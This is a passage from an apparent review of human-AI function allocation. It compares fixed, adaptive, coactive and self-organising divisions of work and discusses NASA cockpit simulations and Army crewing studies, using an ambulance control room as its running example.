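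Since Xu insists on human authority, the remaining disagreement with Shneiderman is about who may start an action, which is a narrower dispute than the labels "tool" and "team member" suggest. Shneiderman wants the person to preview, select and initiate an action, then manage its execution. Xu expects both people and AI systems to initiate actions. In the control room, Shneiderman's rule would stop the agent from sending an ambulance until a dispatcher had chosen to send it, while Xu's would allow the agent to send one if a dispatcher could overrule it. The difference is not always clear. If a trader starts the trend-following algorithm in the morning, whether the trader has also initiated its purchase at 11.42 depends on how large an action one person can meaningfully preview.

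A third school avoids both "tool" and "team member" and uses the term "joint activity". It builds on Woods and Hollnagel's joint cognitive systems and measures how well the whole team performs. McCarthy admits that there are few measurable cases of people and AI together outperforming either alone, but gives one from chemistry. Working alone, chemists were right about 66% of the time and the machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%. The chemists contributed earlier in the process than people did in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled. That may have helped, but one result is not enough to establish it.

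*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* takes a similar position. It leaves open whether AI systems should count as team members and argues for collaborative structures, in which people and machines solve problems together, without attributing the qualities of human teammates to machines. Because people will always notice some things that machines miss, and machines will detect some things that people miss, most tasks will benefit from both. In the paper's example, a chemical accident causes hundreds of casualties, including new kinds of burns. The dispatchers and medical staff work out where to send specialised crews and equipment, while the machine continues to assign ambulances to the region's ordinary emergencies and adjusts to the dispatchers' decisions as they make them.

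This is a better guide for a designer than either label, but it makes it more urgent to settle who has authority. If the machine sends the last nearby ambulance to someone with a broken wrist just before a burns patient needs it, the designer must already have decided whether the dispatchers can call it back and who is responsible for the delay.

Designers do not fully control whether users see an agent as a tool or a teammate. McCarthy cites 1996 research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, in which people were polite even to very basic computer interfaces, and advises designers to assume that users will treat an intelligent system as a teammate whatever its makers call it. Dispatchers in a control room pick up useful information by overhearing one another, so a dispatcher who thinks of the agent as a colleague may assume that it also heard somebody mention a blocked road. If the agent receives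 only telephone calls and vehicle positions, the analyst should record that limit in the model, and the designer should show it clearly on the dispatcher's screen.

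## Should the division of work be fixed in advance?

An ambulance service could decide once, before it starts using the agent, who will rank emergencies, or it could leave part of that decision until calls come in. The main approaches differ in who decides how to divide the work and when.

| Approach | Who settles the division, and when? |
|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | Designers, before the system goes into use |
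| Adaptive automation | Designers write a rule beforehand, and the system applies it during the work |
| Coactive design | Designers support several ways of sharing each activity, and the actors use whichever suits the moment |
| Self-organisation | The actors, as events unfold |

### A fixed allocation

Under a fixed allocation, the service gives each function to an actor and builds its screens, training and procedures around that choice. The division stays the same until somebody redesigns it. Dispatchers always know what the agent is doing, trainers know what to teach, and an investigator can look up who was responsible for a function when something went wrong.

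A fixed division suits work in which few things vary and they hardly affect one another, as on an assembly line. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* contrasts such work with military operations, where many things vary and a change in one can alter the others. In those settings, what an actor can do depends on the circumstances as well as on the actor. A fixed allocation can only be based on what is usually true, so it could assign calls to an agent that usually understands callers better than a call-taker does, even though the agent might do worse with someone who is whispering because an attacker is nearby.

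In Emilie Roth's study of military transport, the machine's schedules were usually out of date, so a fixed division of work that left all the scheduling to the machine would have served the planners badly.

### Adaptive automation

In adaptive automation, functions move between people and machines during the work whenever a condition that designers set in advance is met. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) groups it with adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and dynamic task allocation. In all of these, the system selects which functions to automate, and how far, while it is running.

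The New Orleans 911 tool, which answers calls near a known crash when every call-taker is busy, has a simple trigger of this kind.

Other triggers depend on the person's state. *Man-Machine Teaming* describes an algorithm for a project on partly autonomous drone fleets. The algorithm estimates an operator's mental workload from the complexity and length of the tasks and the operator's competence, allowing for recovery during rest. It uses this estimate to determine when to bring in another person or a more advanced AI system. Its designers preferred an estimate because surveys are slow and other methods need special equipment. In *NeuroTeaming*, Paul, Lafond and Marois adjust the split between a pilot and an autonomous drone using power spectral density, a measure researchers commonly take from recordings of brain activity.

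Setting a trigger is difficult. Suppose the agent takes over ranking whenever at least ten calls are waiting and hands it back when there are fewer. If the queue moves between nine and ten several times in five minutes, responsibility for ranking switches each time, and the dispatchers spend those minutes working out who has it. The service could have the agent start at twelve calls and stop at six, which would prevent most of the switching. But the agent would still take over when the dispatchers were busiest and had the least time to follow what it was doing, and it would later hand back six calls in an order they had not chosen.

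Johnson and his co-authors had worked on such systems for years and found that the main difficulty was deciding what to change and when, and that it was hard to predict how a change would affect the rest of the system. For example, suppose the dispatcher who assigns crews learns about the next hour's work by hearing a colleague rank the calls. A trigger that stops the colleague from ranking them aloud affects both jobs.

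### Calculating when to switch

Designers usually set such triggers using rules of thumb or long studies with human participants. In *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation*, Byeon, Choi and Hwang (2024) propose calculating them in three steps.

1. List every possible allocation of functions within the team.
2. Simulate the team over time under each allocation, in a variety of conditions.
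3. Find the best allocation for each situation.

In this method, a situation consists of inputs such as the physical conditions, the available information and the person's mental workload. The method scores each allocation on how well the team performs the task, how much mental work it gives the person, and how coherent it is (roughly, whether the functions given to each actor belong together). Byeon and his co-authors demonstrate it on a simulated disaster in which a person and a fleet of drones deliver relief supplies over the last stretch of the journey.

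In an invented example, a team scores 90 for performance if the person plans the drones' routes, and the person's workload is 60. If the drones plan their own routes, performance is 80 and workload is 20. If the designer subtracts 0.1 points of performance for each point of workload, the person's planning scores 90 − 6 = 84 and the drones' planning scores 80 − 2 = 78, so the person should plan. If the designer subtracts 0.5 points instead, the scores become 60 and 70, and the drones should plan. Someone must therefore decide how much the operator's workload matters before the computer can find the best allocation.

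The method also needs a short list of allocations, because a computer that ran a million simulations a second would take about 30 trillion years to try all 10²⁷ arrangements of the surveillance aircraft's crew. The person in the demonstration is a computer model, so the results depend on how closely that model resembles a real operator under stress.

### Coactive design

The calculation assigns each function to one actor or another. Johnson and his co-authors object to this framing, citing March, Simon and Guetzkow's observation that an assignment problem, taken literally, leaves out coordination altogether. Coactive design starts from what the actors need from each other.

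Its basic concept is capacity, which is everything an actor needs to perform an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that fetches a drink may have the refrigerator's location and the skill to grip a can, but lack capacity because its battery is low. An actor that lacks capacity has a hard dependency, which another actor must meet or the activity fails. A dependency is soft when the activity can go ahead without help but help would improve it.

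Meeting one dependency can create another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person relies on a guide dog to find the way, which creates a new need for the person to tell the dog where to go.

Designers set out the dependencies in an interdependence table. They use four colours to rate each actor as the performer of a function and as a supporter of whoever performs it.

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
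|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it without help | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it and needs help with the rest | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Two invented rows for the ambulance control room might look like this.

| Function | Agent performs | Dispatcher supports | Dispatcher performs | Agent supports |
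|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the open calls | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Locating a caller who is lost | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |

Either actor could rank the calls alone, so the dependencies in that row are soft. Under the 1983 nuclear method, the service could choose between them by cost. The coactive table also shows that each could improve on the other's work. A dispatcher might catch a call that the agent has ranked too low, and the agent could save a dispatcher time by sorting the obvious cases.

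In the other row, the agent can read the approximate position of the caller's phone, but we assume it cannot coax a frightened person into describing a landmark. If the agent performs the function, it has a hard dependency on the dispatcher. If the dispatcher performs it, the phone's position is useful but not essential.

For each relationship they decide to support, designers then work out three kinds of requirement.

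- **Observability** means that an actor makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the others.
- **Predictability** means that an actor behaves regularly enough for others to rely on it when they plan their own actions.
- **Directability** means that actors can direct one another's behaviour and take direction in return.

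When the agent ranks calls, the dispatcher needs to see which facts put a call at the top. The list must not rearrange while the dispatcher is reading it, and if the dispatcher moves a call up, the agent must leave it there. When the agent handles the lost caller, it has to show that its estimate of the caller's position is approximate, ask for a dispatcher at a point dispatchers have learned to expect, and let the dispatcher take over the conversation.

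A control room built this way could change the division of work several times in an hour, because it supports both arrangements in each row. But designers would have to build and test all of that support. They may reasonably leave out some of the soft dependencies, but if they leave out a hard one, the arrangement that depends on it will fail.

### A ladder of trust

Coactive design doesn't specify how to choose between arrangements when several actors could do the job. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose choosing on the basis of trust, and they illustrate this with four simulated agents that must escape a maze. Trust here is a running estimate that each team member keeps of the others, and the "ladder" is the scale on which this estimate rises and falls.

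1. Analysts describe the mission with an abstraction hierarchy. In the maze, finishing quickly can conflict with gathering as many tokens as possible, because tokens may lie off the shortest route.
2. They establish each agent's capability, meaning whether it can perform a function at this moment. It must have the ability, be in the right place and not be busy.
3. They estimate its predictability, or how likely it is to succeed, using the coactive colours as scores from 3 for green to 0 for red.
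4. They consider its integrity, meaning whether it keeps within the mission's values and its legal and ethical limits, and how it balances its own goals against the team's.
5. Teammates combine these into a trust score and revise it as they learn more.
6. The function goes to the most suitable agent. If its teammates have little trust in that agent, it may go to the next most suitable, provided that agent is also likely to keep within the limits.

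The actors could also negotiate an allocation, which would then serve as a kind of contract between the actor performing the function and those it affects.

The scores for the four roles in the maze are as follows.

| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Helping teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gathering tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
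| Communicating | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Baber and his co-authors treat an agent's total score as a sign of its flexibility, and the collector and the neutral agent have the same total. But if the leader is stuck in a trap, the neutral agent scores 3 for helping and the collector only 1. Suppose the neutral agent has twice passed a trapped teammate on its way to the exit. Its ability score stays at 3, but the others trust it less, so the collector might get the job despite being worse at it.

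The researchers chose the scores to reflect their assumptions about each role. Adding the scores also treats the step from "cannot" to "can do part of it" as equal to the step from "unreliable" to "reliable", and the two may not be equal. When they ran the simulation, trust rose and fell as they had intended. They did not report that teams escaped faster or more safely than with a fixed allocation.

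### Self-organisation

All of these methods require someone to specify the trigger, the relationships or the score in advance. In self-organisation, by contrast, the division of work emerges from what the actors do. One actor responds to an event, and others adjust to that response. If the resulting arrangement suits the situation, it settles and guides what everyone does until the situation changes again. People who work this way rely less on procedures and more on the constraints of the work, such as its purposes and the resources they have.

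The evidence comes from organisations where mistakes can kill people. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US Navy aircraft carriers, which have a strict formal chain of command and follow it much of the time. During complex flight operations, the hierarchy became much flatter. Junior sailors who had the necessary information made critical decisions without asking their superiors, because events on the flight deck moved too fast for them to ask. No plan specified when this change should happen, and people divided the work according to the occasion rather than moving into a second set of fixed roles.

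Bigley and Roberts (2001) found something similar in a large American fire department. As Naikar and Elix recount, the department had several ways of adapting its rigid hierarchy to each fire. The first captain to arrive took command and built an organisation from the crews that followed, filling only the positions the fire needed. People moved between positions as the fire developed. Decisions passed informally to whoever knew most about the problem, even if that person was junior. If the approach wasn't working, the whole team withdrew and regrouped.

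Both studies looked at organisations that perform well, and neither compared them with similar organisations that kept to their formal structure. They show that experienced crews can reorganise themselves without disaster, but not how much the reorganising contributed to their performance. Reorganising also has a drawback, since Lundberg and Rankin found that Swedish crisis workers who improvised in unfamiliar roles sometimes did the job less well than specialists would have, although this was better than leaving the work undone.

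*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* extends the idea to AI with the example of a hypothetical ambulance that crosses a golf course. Software gives the driver the fastest route. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blockage on that route and suggests a detour. At the blockage, the driver sees a way across the grass and takes it, and the software works out new directions from there. Two dispatchers, the driver and the software all shaped the route, though nobody had divided the work among them in advance.

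The software could help only because its designers had allowed for drivers leaving the route. A program that kept directing the ambulance back to the blocked road would have been doing exactly the work allocated to it.

### Cooperation and collaboration in aviation

Regulators need to know how much of this flexibility a system has before they approve it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that cooperates with a person from AI that collaborates with one. The current version of this distinction is in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The paper is non-binding guidance for future rules.

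Both kinds of system belong to Level 2 of the agency's scale, which covers AI that decides or acts automatically under human oversight (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the draft's opening chapters, explains its two halves. In cooperation (Level 2A), the AI system helps a person reach their own goal. In collaboration (Level 2B), the two pursue a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and communicate about it. In both, the person can override the system at any moment. The AI has full authority only at Level 3, where a person may oversee it remotely or be absent altogether.

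In the control room, an agent is cooperating when it finds the nearest crew for a call the dispatcher has picked, and a fixed allocation is enough for this. The agent is collaborating when it works through the queue with the dispatcher, reports that a closer crew will be free in two minutes, and offers to take over the minor calls in the meantime. To collaborate like this, its share of the work has to be able to change.

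The levels do not rank agents by ability, since a service could buy a very capable agent and allow it only to cooperate. At Level 2B, the person and the agent share a goal, but the person is still predominantly responsible.

### What flexibility costs

A flexible division of work requires coordination. In the maze, an agent can either move or send a message each turn, so asking for help delays its progress towards the exit. Messages may also need translating, because a red square is a token to the collector and a trap to the leader. Naikar and Elix describe a further burden on people, who must decide whether, when and how to change the way they work, often with conflicting goals, little time and the knowledge that a mistake could be disastrous. On the many days when a fixed allocation is good enough, it spares them that decision.

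Accountability also becomes harder to trace. Suppose the agent takes over the minor calls at 10.02, a dispatcher takes two of them back at 10.05, and at 10.07 one of the patients stops breathing. Unless the system records each change, nobody may be able to establish who was watching that call. A log would solve part of this, but the dispatcher also needs to know at the time who is watching it. Baber and his co-authors want the whole team of people and machines to be accountable, so that if a person becomes inattentive because they rely on automation, the whole team shares the failure. But Baber, Waterson and Paul Salmon later argued that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system. If so, it is hard to see what the machines' share of the failure would be.

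The fire department is a better model. Its decisions move to whoever has the relevant expertise, but formal authority stays where it was, so a commander always answers for the result. An ambulance service could likewise let the agent and the dispatchers pass the ranking of calls between them while one named person remains in charge of the queue. To be in charge in practice, that person would need to be able to see who has each call and take it back.

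The most serious doubt is whether findings about sailors and firefighters apply to AI agents. People in these teams take over each other's jobs, sometimes without specific training, because they keep track of what their colleagues are doing even while they seem absorbed in their own work. They share an understanding of the organisation's purpose, and other people can usually tell when they are struggling. An agent may have a wider range of abilities than any of them and still lack these qualities. It may also continue with the same apparent confidence when conditions differ from its training data.

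*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues, by contrast, that AI makes self-organisation more necessary. As machines learn to do more of what people do, more tasks could go to either a person or a machine, and designers can't settle every case in advance. This is a good reason to want agents that can take part in self-organisation, but it isn't evidence that they can. The same paper acknowledged in 2023 that most research on flexible allocation still involved one person and one machine. Until researchers have observed agents helping to reorganise work in a busy control room, a service has better grounds for letting dispatchers reassign the agent's work than for letting the agent reassign theirs.

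## How can an allocation be tested, and what have tests shown?

The most direct test of an allocation is to watch the people and the agent at work, but by then the ambulance service has bought the agent, built the screens and trained the dispatchers. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett argue in *Requirements for effective function allocation* that designers should settle the allocation deliberately and early, before the technology and its interfaces exist, while the main trade-offs are still open. Designers therefore need tests they can run on a design, and the simplest requires only arithmetic.

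### Why being able to do each part is not enough

Feigh and Pritchett require that each actor be able to manage its whole set of functions, including teamwork. A designer who checks the functions one at a time can easily miss this requirement.

Suppose a dispatcher spends 25 minutes of a busy hour assigning ambulances and another 25 talking to crews. The service adds an agent that ranks the calls, and the dispatcher must confirm each ranking, which takes 20 seconds. Any dispatcher can confirm a ranking, but confirming 40 in that hour adds 13 minutes and 20 seconds, which brings the dispatcher's work to more than 63 minutes.

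With 20 calls the total would be just under 57 minutes, but the allocation might still fail because calls don't arrive at even intervals. If three rankings appear while the dispatcher is guiding a crew to an address, either the crew or the callers must wait. Unlike a sum, a simulation that tracks when each piece of work is due can show these conflicts.

### How to simulate work

*Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), a companion to Feigh and Pritchett's review, presents models of work that a computer can run. Feigh and Pritchett had both contributed to a NASA project that developed such models for airliner cockpits between 2006 and 2010. Eric Johnson of the Georgia Institute of Technology (not the Johnson of coactive design) described the project in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*.

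The models are built from resources and actions. A resource is an aspect of the surroundings that has a value, such as the aircraft's airspeed. An action is a piece of work that reads or changes resources, such as controlling the airspeed.

If the pilot controls the speed directly, the model needs only that one resource and that one action. If the autopilot controls it, the autopilot repeats the action every 0.02 seconds. The model then also needs a second resource, the target speed, and a second action, in which the pilot updates that target for the autopilot. Each update takes two seconds and happens every minute or whenever an air traffic controller gives a new instruction. The second action is teamwork because it is needed only when two actors share the job.

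The simulation then runs in a loop.

1. The computer lists all the actions in order of when each is next due.
2. It gives the first action on the list to the actor that the allocation specifies.
3. The actor carries it out, which may change some resources.
4. The action sets the time at which it will next be due and goes back into the list.

The time of the next check can depend on the current situation. A careful pilot waits as long as the aircraft would take to reach the next point on the route at maximum speed, then checks progress. At a maximum speed of 300 knots, the pilot would wait two minutes with 10 nautical miles to go and 24 seconds with two nautical miles to go.

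The simulated pilot also has a set limit on capacity. When a new action would exceed it, the pilot delays or interrupts the least important actions and returns to them later.

An abstraction hierarchy links actions, at its lowest level, to the purposes of flying safely and efficiently. The hierarchy contains 21 functions on four levels, and the analyst allocates the functions by specifying which actor carries out each action.

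### Four ways to share a descent

Johnson's team compared four allocations in a simulation of a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles from 31,000 feet. Pilots find this phase of flight hard to fly well.

| Allocation | How the pilot and the automation share the flight path |
|---|---|
| Highly automated | Controllers send instructions straight to the flight computer, which manages the whole route while the pilot checks it. Airlines had not introduced this arrangement. |
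| Mostly automated | The pilot receives the instructions by radio and programs them into the computer, which manages the route. |
| Mixed | The computer manages the route across the ground, and the pilot sets targets for height and speed. |
| Mostly manual | The pilot sets targets for heading, height and speed, and the autopilot only follows them. |

In all four, the pilot lowers the flaps and landing gear and works through the checklists.

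The team tested each allocation in an ordinary descent and in three kinds of abnormal descent, each with three versions. In the abnormal descents, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend too late, sent it on an unexpected route, or failed to warn of a tailwind because nobody had predicted it. The team also varied the pilot's style. An opportunistic pilot deals only with immediate needs, a tactical one makes routine checks, and a strategic one looks ahead. They also limited the pilot to 3, 7 or 50 actions at once, where 50 was effectively no limit. With ten descents, three styles and three limits, there were 90 flights for each allocation and 360 in total.

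Their eight groups of measures came from a review of the problems that earlier researchers had found with allocations.

| Measure | What the team counted or judged |
|---|---|
| Workload | The pilot's actions, the time they took, and any periods over the limit |
| Coherence | The share of functions that belong entirely to one actor |
| Mismatch of responsibility and authority | Functions that the automation performs but the pilot answers for, and the monitoring this causes |
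| Interruption | How often the automation interrupts the pilot's briefings and checklists |
| Boundary conditions | How long the automation is in situations it cannot handle properly |
| Adaptation | Whether the allocation suits each style of working (a judgement, not a count) |
| Stability | The share of actions whose need or timing the pilot did not predict |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land, and height and speed restrictions broken |

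A designer has to read these measures together. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), another companion paper, warns that an allocation may improve one measure by worsening another.

### What the simulated flights showed

The table gives averages from the study. The first row comes from flights in which the pilot had unlimited capacity, and the last from descents in which the controller's clearance came late.

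| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions belonging entirely to one actor | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds spent more than 400 feet off the planned descent | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

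The mixed allocation gave the pilot the most work, because the pilot had to set targets, as in the mostly manual allocation, and also monitor the computer's route, as in the mostly automated one. The pilot's actions added up to 2,396 seconds on average, whereas an ordinary descent lasts about 1,660 seconds, so the pilot was often doing two things at once.

The highly automated allocation involved about 230 fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the flights varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in the time the actions took was not significant either. The kind of work did change, with monitoring making up most of the pilot's actions in the two more automated allocations.

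Johnson explains that taking a function away from an actor may save less work than a designer expects, because the actor may still have to perform some of its actions for other functions and may have to collect information that used to come as a by-product. In the control room, a dispatcher learns where the patients are while ranking the calls. If an agent takes over the ranking, the dispatcher still has to find out where the patients are to assign the ambulances.

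The highly automated allocation tied for last on coherence, although the team had expected it to do well because it gave nearly everything to one actor. The automation received the controllers' instructions, but the pilot still had to confirm them and change radio frequencies, so communication was split between the two.

The mismatch scores depend on an assumption about responsibility. The team treated the autopilot as responsible for heading, vertical speed and airspeed because it is certified for these basic tasks. Baber, Salmon and Waterson argue that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system. Taking the same view of autopilots would add three functions to every column and make the scores 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order would stay the same, but even the mostly manual allocation would make the pilot responsible for work that a machine does.

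No allocation was best in every descent. When the clearance came late, pilots who set their own targets broke fewer height and speed restrictions, because they could order a steep descent directly. In the tailwind, the flight computer did better because it adjusted its targets constantly, while the pilot did so only at intervals. These results give some support for changing the division of work during a flight, though the team tested only fixed allocations. Thrust and landing time did not differ noticeably between the four allocations, so a designer who measured only efficiency would have had no reason to prefer one.

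### How much of this did the modellers put in?

Some of these results follow fairly closely from the simulation's assumptions. In the late descents, the flight computer had a programmed limit on how fast the aircraft could descend. A pilot who noticed the limit could have raised it, but the team assumed that the pilot would not notice, to represent how hard the automation is to understand. That assumption is plausible, but it largely accounts for the automation's poor results.

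The same applies to monitoring. When the simulated pilot could handle only three actions at once, it dropped monitoring first. Monitoring suffered most in the more automated allocations, which relied on it most. The team had given most monitoring a lower priority than other work. Real pilots under pressure might do the same, but the simulation cannot confirm that.

One odd result may be misleading because the simulation simplified the controller's role. In the tailwind, with the mostly manual allocation, strategic pilots broke more restrictions than less careful ones. Their aircraft arrived early and levelled off before the controller's next instruction, which came when the aircraft was too close to the next point to descend properly. The simulated controller was a script that gave instructions at fixed times. A real controller, or a pilot who asked for an earlier clearance, might have prevented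 this.

The model's pilots were also simpler than real ones in that they kept to one style for the whole flight and never forgot a task after an interruption. The team's statistical tests can't show whether the results apply to real pilots, because the variation came from the descents, styles and limits the team chose, not from a sample of pilots. A significant difference means only that the allocation mattered within the model.

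The team counted the measures as valid if they revealed the problems that earlier researchers had described, which they did. This is a reasonable first check. A harder one, which Johnson recommends as the next step, would be to predict how real crews would perform with a new allocation and then test those crews in a flight simulator.

The models are most useful to designers for finding things to investigate. For example, counting the actions showed that the mixed allocation, which looks like a sensible compromise, might overload the pilot. That finding depends less on guesses about psychology than the others do, because it comes mainly from listing what each actor has to do.

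### An attack helicopter that nobody will fly

Simulation is one step in a longer method that American researchers developed for the US Army's next generation of helicopters. Roth, Sushereba and Militello had found that most documented allocation projects used a single method, and they argued for combining several. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (Ernst, Roth and colleagues, 2019) described a version with five activities, which drew on cognitive work analysis, interviews and observations to study how experts think, and simulation. Ernst, Militello and Roth later described a version with six activities, called integrated cognitive analysis.

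The first three provide the basis for a design, and the other three evaluate it. The examples on the right apply them to the ambulance control room.

| Activity | What it might involve in the control room |
|---|---|
| Represent the envisioned world | Describe a night shift three years from now, with the agent in use |
| Identify cognitive requirements | Establish what someone must notice and judge to rank calls well |
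| Identify the demands of the envisioned world | Work out what will be harder than today, such as following an agent that handles 30 calls at once |
| Explore interdependencies | Check what the dispatchers and the agent need from each other, including when the agent fails |
| Model and simulate | Run the shift on a computer and look for times when someone has too much to do |
| Analyse the tradespace | Compare the options and what the service would give up with each |

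The designs emerge between the third and fourth activities, so the researchers study the work before anyone proposes how to divide it, as in cognitive work analysis. The later activities then estimate how a particular allocation would perform over time, which a diagram of possible allocations cannot show.

Ernst and colleagues applied the method to the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, comparing ways of crewing it and of dividing functions between crew and automation during an attack mission. In a related study for the Army, *Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study*, Ernst, Militello and colleagues (2020) examined whether crews could fight in this aircraft and a larger one without being overloaded. They identified seven features of the new aircraft that would probably affect workload, including flying with air-launched drones and managing several levels of automation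 at once. They also pointed out that automating a task gives the crew new and often hidden work, because they must track what the automation is doing, whether it is working properly and what it will do next. This contradicts the common belief that automation removes exactly the work that the task involved.

They nevertheless concluded that the Army was on track to prevent overload that would compromise missions, if it fully funded its research programmes. They urged it to keep testing the cockpit in simulators and in flight. The conclusion was a forecast based on projected workload and a review of technologies still in development.

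Nobody will be able to check it against crews in service, at least for the reconnaissance aircraft, because the Army has cancelled that aircraft and plans to replace it mostly with unmanned systems. Before the cancellation, a separate Mitre analysis, covered in C4ISRNET's *Future Army recon helicopter will still need pilots, study finds*, found that full autonomy would fail to perform more than three quarters of the studied tasks faithfully by 2030. The cancellation doesn't refute either study, since a different set of unmanned systems need not perform the same tasks as one helicopter. But it illustrates a risk of analysing an envisioned system, because a customer can change the mission before anyone learns whether the crewing was right.

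### Experiments on displays

The Army's method borrows from cognitive work analysis, so it matters whether that framework works. The best evidence comes from experiments on ecological interface design, a related approach that uses some of the framework's concepts to decide what a screen should show.

An ecological interface makes the constraints of the work visible. For instance, an air traffic display can show how soon two converging aircraft will reach the crossing point, so the controller does not have to calculate it. Designers hope that people will cope better with an unfamiliar problem if they can see what the situation allows.

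Rasmussen's group at Risø did little experimental testing of its ideas. According to Naikar, later researchers partly made up for this with a comprehensive programme of controlled experiments on ecological interfaces, a programme that other approaches to interface design lacked. The experiments showed that ecological interfaces can lead to better performance than existing interfaces in many types of system, including military systems.

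This is good evidence that designers can use a map of purposes, functions and resources to work out what people need to see, but it is only indirect evidence about allocation. In a comparison of two displays, the same people do the same work with each. If controllers detect more conflicts with the new display, the experiment shows that the display helps them, but not that controllers should do this work instead of software.

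The experiments also draw mainly on the first part of the framework, work domain analysis, but allocation depends heavily on the fourth, social organisation and cooperation analysis. An experiment that does not use a rule for ruling out actors would not reveal a flaw in that rule.

An ecological display can make some otherwise unsafe allocations safe. Any plan that has people take over from an agent, or correct it, assumes that they can understand the situation quickly enough, and they may need the display to do so.

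### Cases from industry

Evidence about allocation and team design comes mostly from projects for paying customers. Naikar reported in 2011 that such projects had influenced real designs and contributed things that standard techniques had not, but that empirical evaluation was lacking. Researchers might have to do this evaluation in a research setting, because a customer with a deadline has little reason to pay for a rival design and a fair comparison.

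The later work on operating a drone from a maritime patrol aircraft shows what evaluation in industry usually means. Elix and Naikar judged it by three criteria:

- impact, meaning whether the customer used the result
- uniqueness, meaning whether the approach offered something that others did not
- feasibility, meaning whether the analysts could finish with the time, money and people available

The project did well on all three criteria, but none of them requires observing a crew using the design. The case for uniqueness is based on how the method differs from normative and descriptive analysis, and that difference does not show that the method produces better teams.

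Researchers could test the proposed design directly by comparing crews on simulated missions. Some crews would use the proposed design, others a design in which everybody can operate the drone, and others one in which only one or two people can. The researchers would count how often each crew lost its target. Since the method is supposed to help people adapt, the missions should also include an unexpected event, such as a sensor failing at a critical moment.

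Testing that last part requires real people. Johnson's team found it difficult to simulate entirely unpredicted events, because the modeller has to write the pilot's response into the model beforehand. An experimenter can surprise a real crew without knowing what the crew will do. Computer models are therefore badly suited to testing the most important claim for cognitive work analysis, that it prepares people for events designers didn't foresee.

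### Is the analysis worth the effort?

Naikar, who supports cognitive work analysis, writes that it is hard to learn and hard to do well, and that this has held back its adoption. Her main response is that she and others have been writing guidance for analysts. At the time, this guidance was furthest advanced for work domain analysis and still needed much more work for the other four parts. The drone project shows that experienced analysts can keep to a schedule, though people new to the method may not.

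Analysts who build simulations take on still more work, because they must list every action and estimate how long each one takes. Johnson defends this effort, arguing that building the model is itself informative because it forces the analyst to think through the monitoring and coordination each allocation would require. The effort seems justified for a cockpit or a control room, where a poor allocation could last for decades, but it is harder to justify for an office that can try software for a week and then cancel it.

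A second criticism is that different analysts produce different models of the same work, a problem Burns, Bisantz and Roth raised in 2004. If so, an allocation might depend on who built the model. The NASA study acknowledges that its coherence scores reflect the modeller's choices as much as the allocation, but argues that a designer can still compare allocations within a single model, as long as the links in the hierarchy are sound.

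The study's own figures suggest that this reply only partly succeeds. The hierarchy places communicating with air traffic control under a broader function, "manage communication". Another analyst might reasonably include only the narrower function. The following scores are recalculated without the broader one.

| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
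| With "manage communication" | 14 of 21 (67%) | 15 of 21 (71%) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Without it | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The mostly manual allocation still comes first, but the highly automated one, which tied for last in the original model, now ties for second. A designer should therefore ignore differences of one function, or have two analysts model the work separately and rely only on the conclusions they share. Using two analysts would also reveal disagreements about the work itself before anything is built.

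The third criticism is the hardest to answer. Few studies have compared cognitive work analysis with rival methods on the same allocation problem to see which produces the better team. Roth and colleagues documented that projects usually use only one method, which makes such comparisons rare.

Other allocation methods are not much better proven. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, which screened 8,729 sources, found that many of the methods published since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive. A service that rejects cognitive work analysis for lack of proof will therefore probably end up with a method that has no more proof. It is more sensible to choose a method for the questions it makes designers ask, and to test the resulting allocation separately.

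### Testing with an AI agent

The automation in the NASA simulation was a conventional autopilot and flight computer, whose rules the modellers could write down. Nobody can list in advance what an agent built on a language model will do in each situation, so a modeller would have to either guess its behaviour or connect the agent itself to the simulation. Connecting the agent is better, because the guesses would otherwise determine the results.

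Language models may also help designers do the analysis. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* proposes using them, along with simulators, to improve the existing methods for nuclear plants. This use would not test how well an agent shares work with operators. The review also cites an evaluation of the US nuclear regulator's guidance as applied to automation whose share of the work changes during operation. The guidance was adequate for reviewing how operators monitor the automation and detect its failures, but not for reviewing what triggers a change or how the operators' roles shift.

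An ambulance service could start by having the agent rank live calls without showing anyone the results, then comparing its rankings with the dispatchers'. This is safe and would show how well the agent performs the taskwork, but it would reveal nothing about the teamwork, because the dispatchers would work as before, without checking the agent, waiting for it or relying on it.

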